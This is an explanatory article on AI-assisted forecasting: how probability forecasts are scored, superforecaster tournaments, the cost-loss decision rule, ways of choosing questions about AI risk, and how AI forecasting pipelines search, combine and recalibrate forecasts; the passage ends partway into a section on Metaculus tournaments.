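# AI-assisted forecasting of societal change and extreme risks from advanced AI

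## Probability forecasts and how they are judged

AI-assisted forecasting uses artificial intelligence, usually a language model that can search for news and data, to estimate the probability of future events. It has worked best so far on questions that are settled within months, such as the price of oil or the spread of an outbreak. It would be harder to use it to anticipate the rapid social and economic change, and the possible catastrophes, that advanced AI may itself cause.

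A finance ministry might have to decide whether to spend $1 billion on backup systems for hospitals and payments, in case an AI-run cyberattack disables the existing ones. Without the backups, such an attack would cost the country $50 billion. If no attack comes, the backups will have been of no use. The ministry has to decide before it knows, because backups ordered after an attack would arrive too late. It needs a probability of attack that it has some reason to trust, and a rule for deciding from that probability whether to buy the backups.

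### Judgmental forecasts

Where records are plentiful, forecasters can estimate a probability largely by counting past events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the annual risk of death from a terrorist attack in the United States at 1 in 3.5 million, based on the years 1970 to 2007. No such count exists for a war with North Korea, or for the attack that worries the ministry. In judgmental forecasting, a person or AI system weighs the available evidence and states a probability as a degree of belief.

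People have long disputed whether a one-off event has a probability. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes were among the doubters. The usual reply is that every event is unique in some respect, and that much depends on which other events it is grouped with. The dispute matters less in practice than it seems, because forecasters can be judged on many events. A single forecast of 70% is not refuted when the event fails to happen, but comparing several hundred forecasts with their outcomes gives quite good evidence about the forecaster.

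Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. To forecast whether a prime minister will fall by December, they might start with the share of prime ministers in similar coalitions who fell within a similar period. They then adjust for the particulars of the case. Psychologists call the starting point the "outside view", and there is some evidence that it matters a lot for accuracy. In one tournament, forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had applied from their training. Using comparison classes was the only principle that had a significant positive correlation with accuracy, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). Forecasters still have to choose which class of past events to use. An AI-run attack on hospitals resembles earlier cyberattacks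 in some ways and the arrival of a new weapon in others, and the two classes can lead to different starting points.

The forecast also has to be a number. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff to assess the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs put the chance of success at roughly 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance", which Kennedy allegedly took to mean better odds. Mellers and colleagues use the story to warn against verbal estimates. They add that the lower and upper quartiles of readers' interpretations of "possible" have differed by as much as 43 percentage points.

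Finally, the question must resolve, meaning that its outcome must be known at some date so that someone can score the forecast. One tournament asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would "resign, lose re-election/confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office before 1 January 2012". The wording is clumsy because it has to prevent arguments about the outcome by specifying the person, the deadline and the ways of leaving office that count.

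### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 20% of the events given a probability of 20% should occur. People can be well calibrated under the right conditions. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. Overconfidence was 3% overall and 1% among people who had received training and worked in teams.

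Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, however. Suppose that 60 of 200 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not show which events are more likely. A second forecaster gives 90% to 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 happen. These forecasts are equally well calibrated and far more useful. The Brier score, a measure of accuracy, reflects this difference. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.09.

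On a single question, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, a penalty sixteen times as large. Squaring the error prevents forecasters from improving their expected score by exaggerating, which a simpler rule can reward. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a weather forecaster who believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and whose payment equals the probability she gave to whatever happens. She can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she reports her beliefs, but 0.70 if she declares sun to be certain.

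Under the Brier score she would not. Let a forecaster believe that an event has probability p, and let her report q. The penalty she expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on what she reports. The term (q − p)² is zero if she reports what she believes and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) calculates an expected penalty of 0.24 for an honest report of a 60% belief. Reporting 100% instead would raise it to 0.40. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when only the honest report gives the lowest expected penalty.

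The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Her expected score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), and setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which holds only at q = p. With the sign reversed and logarithms to base 2, the score is a penalty in bits, the unit of information theory. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) interprets this penalty as the amount the forecaster learns from the outcome, so someone who thought an event nearly certain learns little when it happens.

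| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log penalty, event happens | Log penalty, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | infinite |

The two scores differ most in how they treat extreme forecasts. A forecaster who is certain and wrong loses one point under the Brier score, but under the logarithmic score the loss is infinite and no later success can offset it. Both scores are widely used. Among public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The choice between them matters most for very small probabilities, where the Brier score hardly distinguishes 1% from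 0.1%.

### The tournaments that identified superforecasters

Scoring rules made it possible to test whether some people are reliably better forecasters than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed political experts from 1987 to 2003 and found them persistently overconfident, and no more accurate in their own specialities than non-specialists. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments among five university teams. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, also a psychologist, ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

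*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which the team randomly assigned the tournament's volunteers to work alone, alone with sight of the crowd's forecasts, or in teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of probability training. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy. After the first year, the researchers placed the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, in five teams of twelve known as superforecasters.

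In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin. In the first week after a question opened, their average Brier score was 0.25, against 0.38 to 0.46 for the other groups. In its last week it was 0.07, against 0.16 to 0.26. (The tournament used the original form of the score, which adds the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes" and so runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question, halving it gives the form in the table above.)

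If the first year's leaders had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back toward the average in the second year, but as a group they did not. Individuals were less stable. By Kokotajlo's account, roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. The second-year scores are also harder to interpret because the researchers had put the newly named superforecasters together in teams of twelve, which probably helped them. Mellers and her co-workers acknowledge this in their 2015 paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, and describe superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created".

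The best-known measure of superforecasters' advantage comes from the same paper. According to the Hindustan Times's summary, superforecasters discriminated between events that would and would not happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Discrimination here means giving higher probabilities to the events that go on to happen. Kokotajlo quotes a different comparison from Tetlock's work, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Both comparisons put the superforecasters' advantage at more than six months. It is unclear how far this applies to other subjects, because information goes out of date at different rates, from days for the weather to decades for the climate.

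### From a probability to a decision

The ministry can now use its forecast. Call the cost of protection C, the loss that protection prevents L, and the probability of the attack p. If the ministry does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If it buys the backups, it pays C whether or not the attack comes. Buying is the cheaper course on average when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C/L.

This is the cost-loss rule, familiar from weather forecasting. If the backups cost $1 billion (C) and the loss they prevent is $50 billion (L), the threshold is 2%. The backups are worth buying at a probability of 4%, when the expected loss is $2 billion, but not at 1%, when it is $500 million.

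So the ministry needs to know whether the probability of an attack, which is almost certainly low, is above or below 2%. Average accuracy scores are a poor guide to whether a forecaster gets this right. Suppose the right figure is 4% and the forecaster reports 1%. By the formula above, the error adds 0.03² = 0.0009 to the expected Brier penalty, which is too small to notice in any tournament average. But it leads the ministry to turn down protection worth $1 billion more than it costs. If the right figure is instead 75% and the forecaster reports 55%, the error adds 0.04, more than forty times as much, but the ministry buys the backups either way.

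*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) sets out an alternative scoring rule in which all that matters about a forecast is whether it lies above or below a threshold, the chosen cost-loss ratio. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 4% expects the same score for reporting 40% if both are on the same side of the threshold. A ministry that used it would learn only how well the forecaster had served this decision, not how well the forecasts would serve decisions with other thresholds.

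Coarse probability scales make forecasts less accurate for the same reason. The 2019 review by Mellers and colleagues reports that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10 points made them significantly less accurate, so the finer distinctions carried real information. Such rounding turns both 1% and 4% into zero.

This simple rule assumes that the backups prevent the whole loss; if they prevent half, the threshold doubles to 4%. It also assumes that the ministry is indifferent between one loss of $50 billion and fifty losses of $1 billion. A government that would find the single large loss harder to absorb should act at a lower probability. L is also a forecast. If the loss could be anywhere from $20 billion to $100 billion, the threshold could be anywhere from 5% to 1%, so a better estimate of the damage may help the ministry as much as a better estimate of the probability.

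### Societal change and extreme risk

Forecasts about advanced AI concern two kinds of outcome, societal change and extreme risks, and neither closely resembles the questions in forecasting tournaments. Societal change covers broad shifts in work, incomes, politics and institutions, such as a lasting fall in demand for office workers. An extreme risk is an event of low or unknown probability that could kill very many people or permanently damage society, such as a pandemic engineered with the help of an AI system.

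The most obvious difference is the time horizon. Questions in the first two years of the IARPA tournaments stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Kokotajlo reads the evidence as suggesting that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years out, and much less so at five, ten or twenty. Long horizons also delay feedback, so someone who forecasts the labour market of 2046 will not learn from the score in time to improve.

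Precedents are scarce as well. As Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, analysts who want to predict the spillover from a civil war cannot observe thousands of versions of it. They can only compare it with earlier wars, which are few and unlike one another. For catastrophes, a base rate may even be misleading. Where rare and enormous events cause most of the harm, one would expect a quiet historical record before the first of them. The tournaments offer little guidance on this point, because their organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, well above the ministry's threshold of 2%.

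Judging a forecast also requires agreement on what happened. In 2023 analysts were still debating whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria amounted to a cessation of hostilities, even though people could observe the events in question. Whether AI caused a rise in unemployment is harder to settle, because the answer depends on what employment would have been without it.

These differences limit what anyone can infer from the recent success of AI forecasters, which now match superforecasters on short-range questions, according to one July 2026 analysis. The Hindustan Times notes that the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which an AI system won for the first time in September, has a horizon of four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told the paper that he thinks human judgment is still better for forecasts that look years ahead. Competent AI forecasters have not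 existed long enough to test this rigorously.

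## Choosing what to forecast

In the tournaments described so far, forecasters answered questions that someone else had written. A government worried about advanced AI has to write its own, and its worries are usually too vague to score. For example, "AI could destabilise the labour market" has no date, threshold or data source. A question with all three would be "Will the US Bureau of Labor Statistics report an unemployment rate above 8% for any month of 2028?"

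That question will resolve, but it captures only part of the worry. A recession unrelated to AI could push unemployment above 8%. AI could also do great damage while unemployment stays at 5%, if people who lost office jobs took worse-paid work or stopped looking, since the official rate counts neither group as unemployed. The government could add a second condition, such as a steeper fall in employment in the occupations where firms use AI most. This would exclude many ordinary recessions, but it would make the question harder to forecast and still would not establish what caused the fall.

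A forecasting question can be much easier or harder to satisfy than the idea it is based on. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) shows experts' suggestions about AI next to the questions that a writing team made from them. One expert named as a warning sign that AI-written review articles would supersede those by human academics. The finished question required only three AI-written reviews in reasonably prominent journals, which is a much easier condition to meet. Another expert imagined a new generation of AI researchers who cared about safety. That question required 80% of young researchers to agree in a survey that safety matters, and also required the US Congress to mention AI safety as often as the environment, which together are probably much harder to satisfy than the expert's idea.

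### FRI's conditional trees

These questions came from a project that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Its "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. FRI defined this as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. Because that question may not resolve until 2100, FRI looked for earlier events that would change people's estimates of the risk.

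The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first stated their probability of extinction. They then brainstormed events that they thought were at least 10% likely by a given year, often 2030, and that would raise their estimate a lot. They chose the best candidate, described it in more detail and said what their probability of extinction would be if it happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event makes later outcomes more or less likely. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

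The writing team turned the suggestions into 75 questions. They drafted several versions of each and looked for cases where the question would resolve "yes" although the feared event had not happened, or "no" although it had. They also changed thresholds that made the answer too predictable.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. FRI used these snap judgments, along with rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a short list. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question on that list, estimating how likely the indicator was and how likely extinction would be if it occurred. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated random selections from the same list.

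FRI found its 21 interviewees through its funders and its own contacts, so they were not a representative sample of AI experts. Thirteen of them put the risk of extinction above 10%, whereas the median expert in an earlier FRI tournament had put it at 3%. The candidate indicators therefore came mostly from people who were already worried about this risk.

### Ranking questions by value of information

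FRI ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind about the ultimate question. If U is the ultimate outcome and c is the indicator, then

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U given not c), P(U)).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no outcome whose probability moves from b to a, it is

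KL(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

VOI is the amount by which the forecaster expects the indicator to reduce her logarithmic penalty on the ultimate question. With logarithms to base 2, it is measured in bits, like the penalty in the previous section. FRI then divides VOI by the penalty she expects now, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is her current P(U). No indicator could achieve a larger reduction than this, so the result is the share of her uncertainty that she expects the indicator to remove.

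Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance to a lasting collapse in demand for office workers by 2035. She thinks there is a 20% chance that graduate hiring falls by a third by 2028, and that such a fall would raise the risk of collapse to 30%. For her forecasts to be consistent, the risk without the fall must be (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.30)/0.80 = 5%. The two divergences are 0.222 and 0.024 bits, so VOI is 0.20 × 0.222 + 0.80 × 0.024 = 0.064 bits. The maximum VOI for a 10% forecast is 0.469 bits, so this indicator would remove about 14% of her uncertainty on average. The table compares it with two other invented indicators.

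| Indicator, by 2028 | Chance of indicator | Risk of collapse if it happens | Risk if it does not | VOI | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate hiring falls by a third | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.064 bits | 14% |
| Office employment halves in one large economy | 1% | 80% | 9.3% | 0.020 bits | 4% |
| Office wages fall behind inflation | 50% | 18% | 2% | 0.058 bits | 12% |

The halving of office employment would be by far the most alarming news, but it scores lowest because it is so unlikely. Wages score almost as high as graduate hiring, but they may be useless for a particular decision. If a government would start a retraining programme only when the risk exceeded 20%, news about graduate hiring could change its decision but news about wages could not. VOI measures changes in belief and does not account for such thresholds.

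In FRI's results, the superforecasters gave their highest ratings to questions about visible harm, and the experts gave theirs to questions about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters: share of maximum VOI | Experts: share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 1 million deaths that no human intended, and experts judge that the response has not reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
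| AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
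| Investment in AI is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention to safety | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The order means little because the samples were so small. Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the one about people losing access to money and voting came first mainly because of one superforecaster. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which works out at 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. After correcting for multiple comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in either group.

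They had more success in a comparison with popular AI questions on the public platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the superforecasters rated FRI's as nine times more informative on average (p = 0.025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favoured FRI, because most of its questions had been selected for informativeness with the help of the same superforecasters, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity and were never meant as indicators of extinction.

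It is also unclear whether forecasters would change their minds the way they predict they would. In July 2023 the superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%. When seven of them answered a follow-up survey in early 2024, it was 0.94%, because one had moved from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. None of the indicators had reached its deadline by then. FRI can first test the predictions in 2030, by asking participants for new estimates and comparing them with the ones they said they would give.

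### Scanning for threats that nobody listed

Interviews can only produce threats that the interviewees think of. In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, Nuño Sempere, who co-founded the early-warning group Sentinel, warns against relying on a fixed list. He did not foresee that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group, would march on Moscow in 2023, or that he would then turn back. Lists of deliberate threats can also fail because an attacker who sees governments preparing for biological weapons may choose something else.

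According to Sempere, Sentinel processes millions of news items, 20,000 to 40,000 subreddits (discussion boards on Reddit) and hundreds of Twitter accounts each week, looking for signs of large-scale catastrophe. Language models do the first sorting, according to Sentinel's newsletter, and human forecasters then examine what remains and estimate the probabilities of the top risks. When they judge a risk high enough, they are supposed to alert a reserve team that can start an emergency response.

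According to Sempere and Sur's *Sentinel Funding Memo* (2024), the human forecasters belong to Samotsvety, a team that won the CSET-Foretell forecasting competition with a relative Brier score about twice as good as the runner-up's. But that competition gave people the questions to forecast, so it did not test whether language models can pick the right few items out of the roughly 2 million that Sentinel was scanning each week in 2024.

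A test of the scanner would have to count hits, misses and false alarms. False alarms are the easiest to count and could be numerous. If the models wrongly flagged one item in 10,000, the forecasters (four in 2024) would have to read 200 irrelevant items every week. A stricter filter would reduce that number but discard more real warnings. Misses are harder to count because no one reads the discarded items unless a later disaster prompts someone to check. Sempere and Sur's evidence gives some reason to trust the probabilities that people assign to flagged items, but it does not establish how well the scanning works.

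### AI systems that write their own questions

Writing good questions by hand is slow. FRI needed more than 20 interviews and a team of writers to produce 75, and its researchers suggest that language models could do some of this work. The forecasting company FutureSearch has built a system that uses them to write questions on a larger scale. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and reports tests of it.

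The system starts from "seeds", which are texts that suggest a subject. The researchers used 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. For each seed, an AI agent searched the web and proposed one to seven rough questions, and another agent added exact conditions for resolving them. Other agents rated each question for quality, lack of ambiguity and whether an AI system could resolve it, and a question needed the top rating on all three. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 of the 14,073 draft questions were left, all written in the autumn of 2025 and due to resolve by the end of that year.

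A human forecaster checked a random 100 of the system's questions and found three that should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 96% of the system's questions are sound. The historical figure on Metaculus, where people write the questions, is about 92%. The system also resolves its own questions, with an error rate of roughly 5%.

It is less clear whether the questions are useful. When outside forecasters rated 149 of them, they accepted 75%, rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and judged the other 17% resolvable but trivial or uninteresting. More capable models forecast the questions more accurately, which shows that the set can be used to tell good forecasters from bad ones. But even the accepted questions may not help anyone make a decision. The full set includes questions on drug approvals and possible clashes between NATO and Russia, along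 with one on whether the Haas team will score 55 points in Formula 1. The researchers treated relevance to decisions as a secondary aim because it depends on who is deciding, and they left a focus on biosecurity or AI development to future work.

Questions generated from articles about past events have other faults. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) prompts a language model to write questions whose answers an article states explicitly, which is an easy way to produce training material for AI forecasters. But the news mostly reports things that happened, so yes-or-no questions made from it tend to resolve "yes", according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). FutureSearch avoided this problem by writing its questions before the outcomes were known, and only 29% of them resolved "yes".

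Companies already offer this kind of service to decision-makers. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News that the most advanced models can write their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the outcomes. He also said that companies want to know how to monitor risks. His claim about the models would be easier to assess if managers at such companies rated questions without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, or if researchers applied FRI's VOI ratings to both human-written and AI-written questions.

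### Questions that are easy to settle

Critics often object that forecasting favours questions with clear answers over questions that matter, and FRI's data give this some support. Harm from AI accounted for 20% of the topics in FRI's own set but only 7% of those on the public platforms, while alignment accounted for 20% and 12%. An FRI researcher compared 31 of the experts' suggestions about alignment with the platforms' questions and found that those questions wholly or mostly covered only two.

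A good reason to keep some questions that resolve soon is that no one can learn whose judgment to trust until questions are settled. But this does not justify choosing subjects because they are easy to measure.

FRI responds by using questions that resolve soon as indicators of outcomes that matter. This works only if the forecasters are right about how the two are connected. For example, an analyst might wrongly believe that falling graduate hiring makes a collapse in office work three times as likely. There is little evidence on how accurate people are at such conditional forecasts.

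Experts can also settle questions that no statistic can. A panel's opinion decides FRI's question about dangerous pathogens. Another question resolves "yes" if the researcher Joe Carlsmith is at least 90% confident that an AI system meets his definition of an advanced, planning and strategically aware system. Such questions closely match the original concern, but forecasters must predict what the experts will think, and the experts may be wrong.

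Sempere asks organisations to say in advance which decisions a forecast will inform, and thinks forecasters would be glad to work on questions chosen this way. The finance ministry considering backup systems would then ask for the probability that an AI-run attack disables hospitals or payments during the years the backups would cover. It would still have to define "disables", perhaps as an outage of more than three days across a third of the country's hospitals. It should base that definition on the losses the backups would prevent, even if the resulting probability is only 1% or 4% and the question would be dull in a tournament.

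## How an AI forecaster arrives at a probability

Once a question has a deadline and a rule for resolving it, someone can put it to an AI forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander described trying this in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July 2026. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and he asked how likely it was that the US rate of such infections would halve by 2040.

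The forecaster belonged to FutureSearch, the company behind the question-writing system in the previous section. Within two minutes it had read 16 websites and started three subagents to work on parts of the problem. The forecast, which cost Alexander $8, came after five minutes. It gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources.

The system's explanation starts with the historical record. More than 200 viruses cause colds, 50 years of vaccine research have failed, and rhinovirus infections fell only modestly during the COVID-19 lockdowns. The explanation then lists the steps needed for success. The project must develop a product, win approval for it and persuade people to use it regularly against a mild illness. If a plan needs four steps, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has a chance of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Multiplying gives too low a figure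 when several routes lead to the same outcome. For example, cleaner indoor air might reduce infections without a vaccine. Some of the system's doubt was about how the question would resolve, because the United States does not routinely count colds across the population, so a real halving might be hard to demonstrate.

### Two pipelines

FutureSearch's system consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that directs the model's searches, repeated forecasts and corrections. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the scaffold that the company Cassi used on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI forecasters. A language model first breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. For Alexander's question, the sub-questions might include how far infections fell in 2020 or how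 long new vaccines take to win approval. The program retrieves web pages and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. An ensemble of models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, then produces forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives a final probability.

For questions from a prediction platform, Cassi also compares its forecast with the market price. When the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The finance ministry probably couldn't use it, because a question written for the ministry's own decision is unlikely to have a market price. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 Cassi had refined how its system gathers and organises information but kept the overall design.

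xAI's entry was much simpler. The company gave its Grok model the question and some tools for searching and running code, generated eight forecasts and averaged them. Even so, it tied with Cassi on the leaderboard in January 2026.

The hedge fund Bridgewater has published the most detailed tests of what each step contributes. In its AIA Forecaster, ten agents research the question separately and a supervising model tries to settle their disagreements. A statistical correction called Platt scaling then moves the result away from 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of the system with and without these parts on ForecastBench questions.

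| Version of the AIA Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| One forecast, with repeated search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten, revised by the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten, with Platt scaling but no supervisor | 0.1076 |
| Full system | 0.1076 |

### Searching more than once

Earlier researchers had found that giving a language model access to news hardly improved its forecasts. Their systems typically wrote a few queries at the start and used whatever came back. When Alur and colleagues copied this method with one search service, the score was 0.1217 (lower is better), barely better than with no search. Agents that could read the results and decide what to look for next scored 0.1182 with the same service and 0.1140 with a different one.

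These questions had already resolved, so leakage, which the next section covers, could have inflated the apparent benefit of search. But the researchers also ran the system on live prediction markets in August 2025. On the 64 markets that soon closed, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Always answering 50% would have scored better than the system did without search, when the model had no information about events after its training.

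A long search can also leave a model with more text than it handles well. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) therefore keeps a running summary of its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions, and updates it at each of up to ten steps. Murphy tested this agent on 400 ForecastBench questions against an otherwise similar one that kept no summary. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the summary raised accuracy from 70.2 to 73.2 on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. With GPT-5.4, it made no clear difference.

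### Combining several forecasts

The same system can give quite different answers to the same question on different runs, because one run misses an important article or settles on the wrong base rate. Averaging the runs reduces this problem. Suppose two runs give 40% and 80%. If the event happens, their Brier penalties are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, while the penalty for the average forecast of 60% is 0.16. If the event does not happen, the two runs' penalties average 0.40, and the average forecast's penalty is 0.36. The difference is 0.04 in both cases, which is the variance of the two forecasts. The average forecast always scores at least as well as a randomly picked run would on average. Averaging helps more when the runs disagree more, but it cannot remove an error that all the runs share.

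In Bridgewater's tests, most of the gain from combining forecasts came from the first five. The mean, the median and an average that dropped the highest and lowest forecasts performed almost equally well. Metaculus (2026) reports that 86% of the prize-winning entries in its autumn 2025 tournament for AI forecasters, or bots, combined several forecasts. When Metaculus combined forecasts from different bots in its spring 2026 tournament, teams of the best two to ten did slightly better than the best bot alone, but teams of 30 or more did worse because they included weaker bots.

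It is less clear that a supervising model improves on an average. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read the ten forecasts and give its own, it scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers. When asked to choose the best of the ten, it did even worse, scoring 0.1191. The supervisor in the finished system instead looks for points of disagreement, such as the correct base rate, and runs new searches to settle them. Its forecast replaces the average only if it reports high confidence in the change.

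This version scored 0.1125, which beat the average by 0.0015. That improvement could be noise, because it is slightly smaller than the difference between the paper's two estimates for a single forecast, 0.1182 and 0.1199. The full system also did no better than Platt scaling applied to the plain average. Murphy tried a similar supervisor in preliminary work and found it less accurate than the mean.

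### Recalibration and capping

Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge by giving probabilities too close to 50%. A model might give 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. The researchers suspect that this comes from the stage of training that uses people's ratings of answers to shape the model's behaviour.

Platt scaling corrects such a bias by adjusting the log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 70% means odds of about 2.33 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. The method multiplies the log-odds by a and adds b to give a new probability p′:

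log(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b.

With a = 1.5 and b = 0, log-odds of 0.847 become 1.271, or odds of 3.56 to 1, so a 70% forecast becomes about 78%. When b is zero, an a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50% and an a below 1 pulls them toward it. A positive or negative b shifts all forecasts up or down, which can correct a forecaster whose probabilities are generally too low or too high. Developers can estimate both numbers from resolved questions. Bridgewater used a fixed a of √3, about 1.73, from earlier research to avoid tuning the system on the questions used to test it.

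Changing 70% to 78% lowers the Brier penalty from 0.09 to 0.05 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.49 to 0.61 if it does not. The change improves the average score only if events the model puts at 70% happen more than about 74% of the time. The effect on small probabilities can matter more for a decision. With a = 1.5, a forecast of 4% becomes 0.8%, which would move it from above the finance ministry's 2% threshold to below it. Bridgewater's largest gains came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, so those gains are weak evidence that the adjustment suits rare events.

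The correction does not suit every model. In Bridgewater's test, it improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, but only to 0.1104 when the researchers estimated the adjustment from a different set of questions. Metaculus found an average improvement of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions when it recalibrated bots from two of its tournaments. But Murphy found no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Cassi omits the step because it considers current models broadly well calibrated. Newer models may hedge less. One developer who switched to Claude Opus 4.6 during the spring 2026 tournament reported that it was overconfident, and multiplying an overconfident model's log-odds by 1.5 would make it more so.

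Many developers also limit how extreme their forecasts can be. Murphy's agent, for example, replaces anything above 98% with 98% and anything below 2% with 2%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a wrong forecast is about 10 bits at 99.9% and 5.6 bits at 98%. When the forecast is right, the cap adds less than 0.03 bits to the penalty. Capping 99.9% forecasts therefore improves the average score if more than about 1 in 160 of them are wrong, which is plausible for a system that sometimes misreads the question. However, the limits also prevent the system from reporting the very small probabilities that matter for catastrophes.

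### Evidence from Metaculus's tournaments

Bridgewater and Murphy changed one part of a system at a time. Metaculus has run some similar experiments, but much of its evidence comes from surveys of developers, whose bots differ in many ways.

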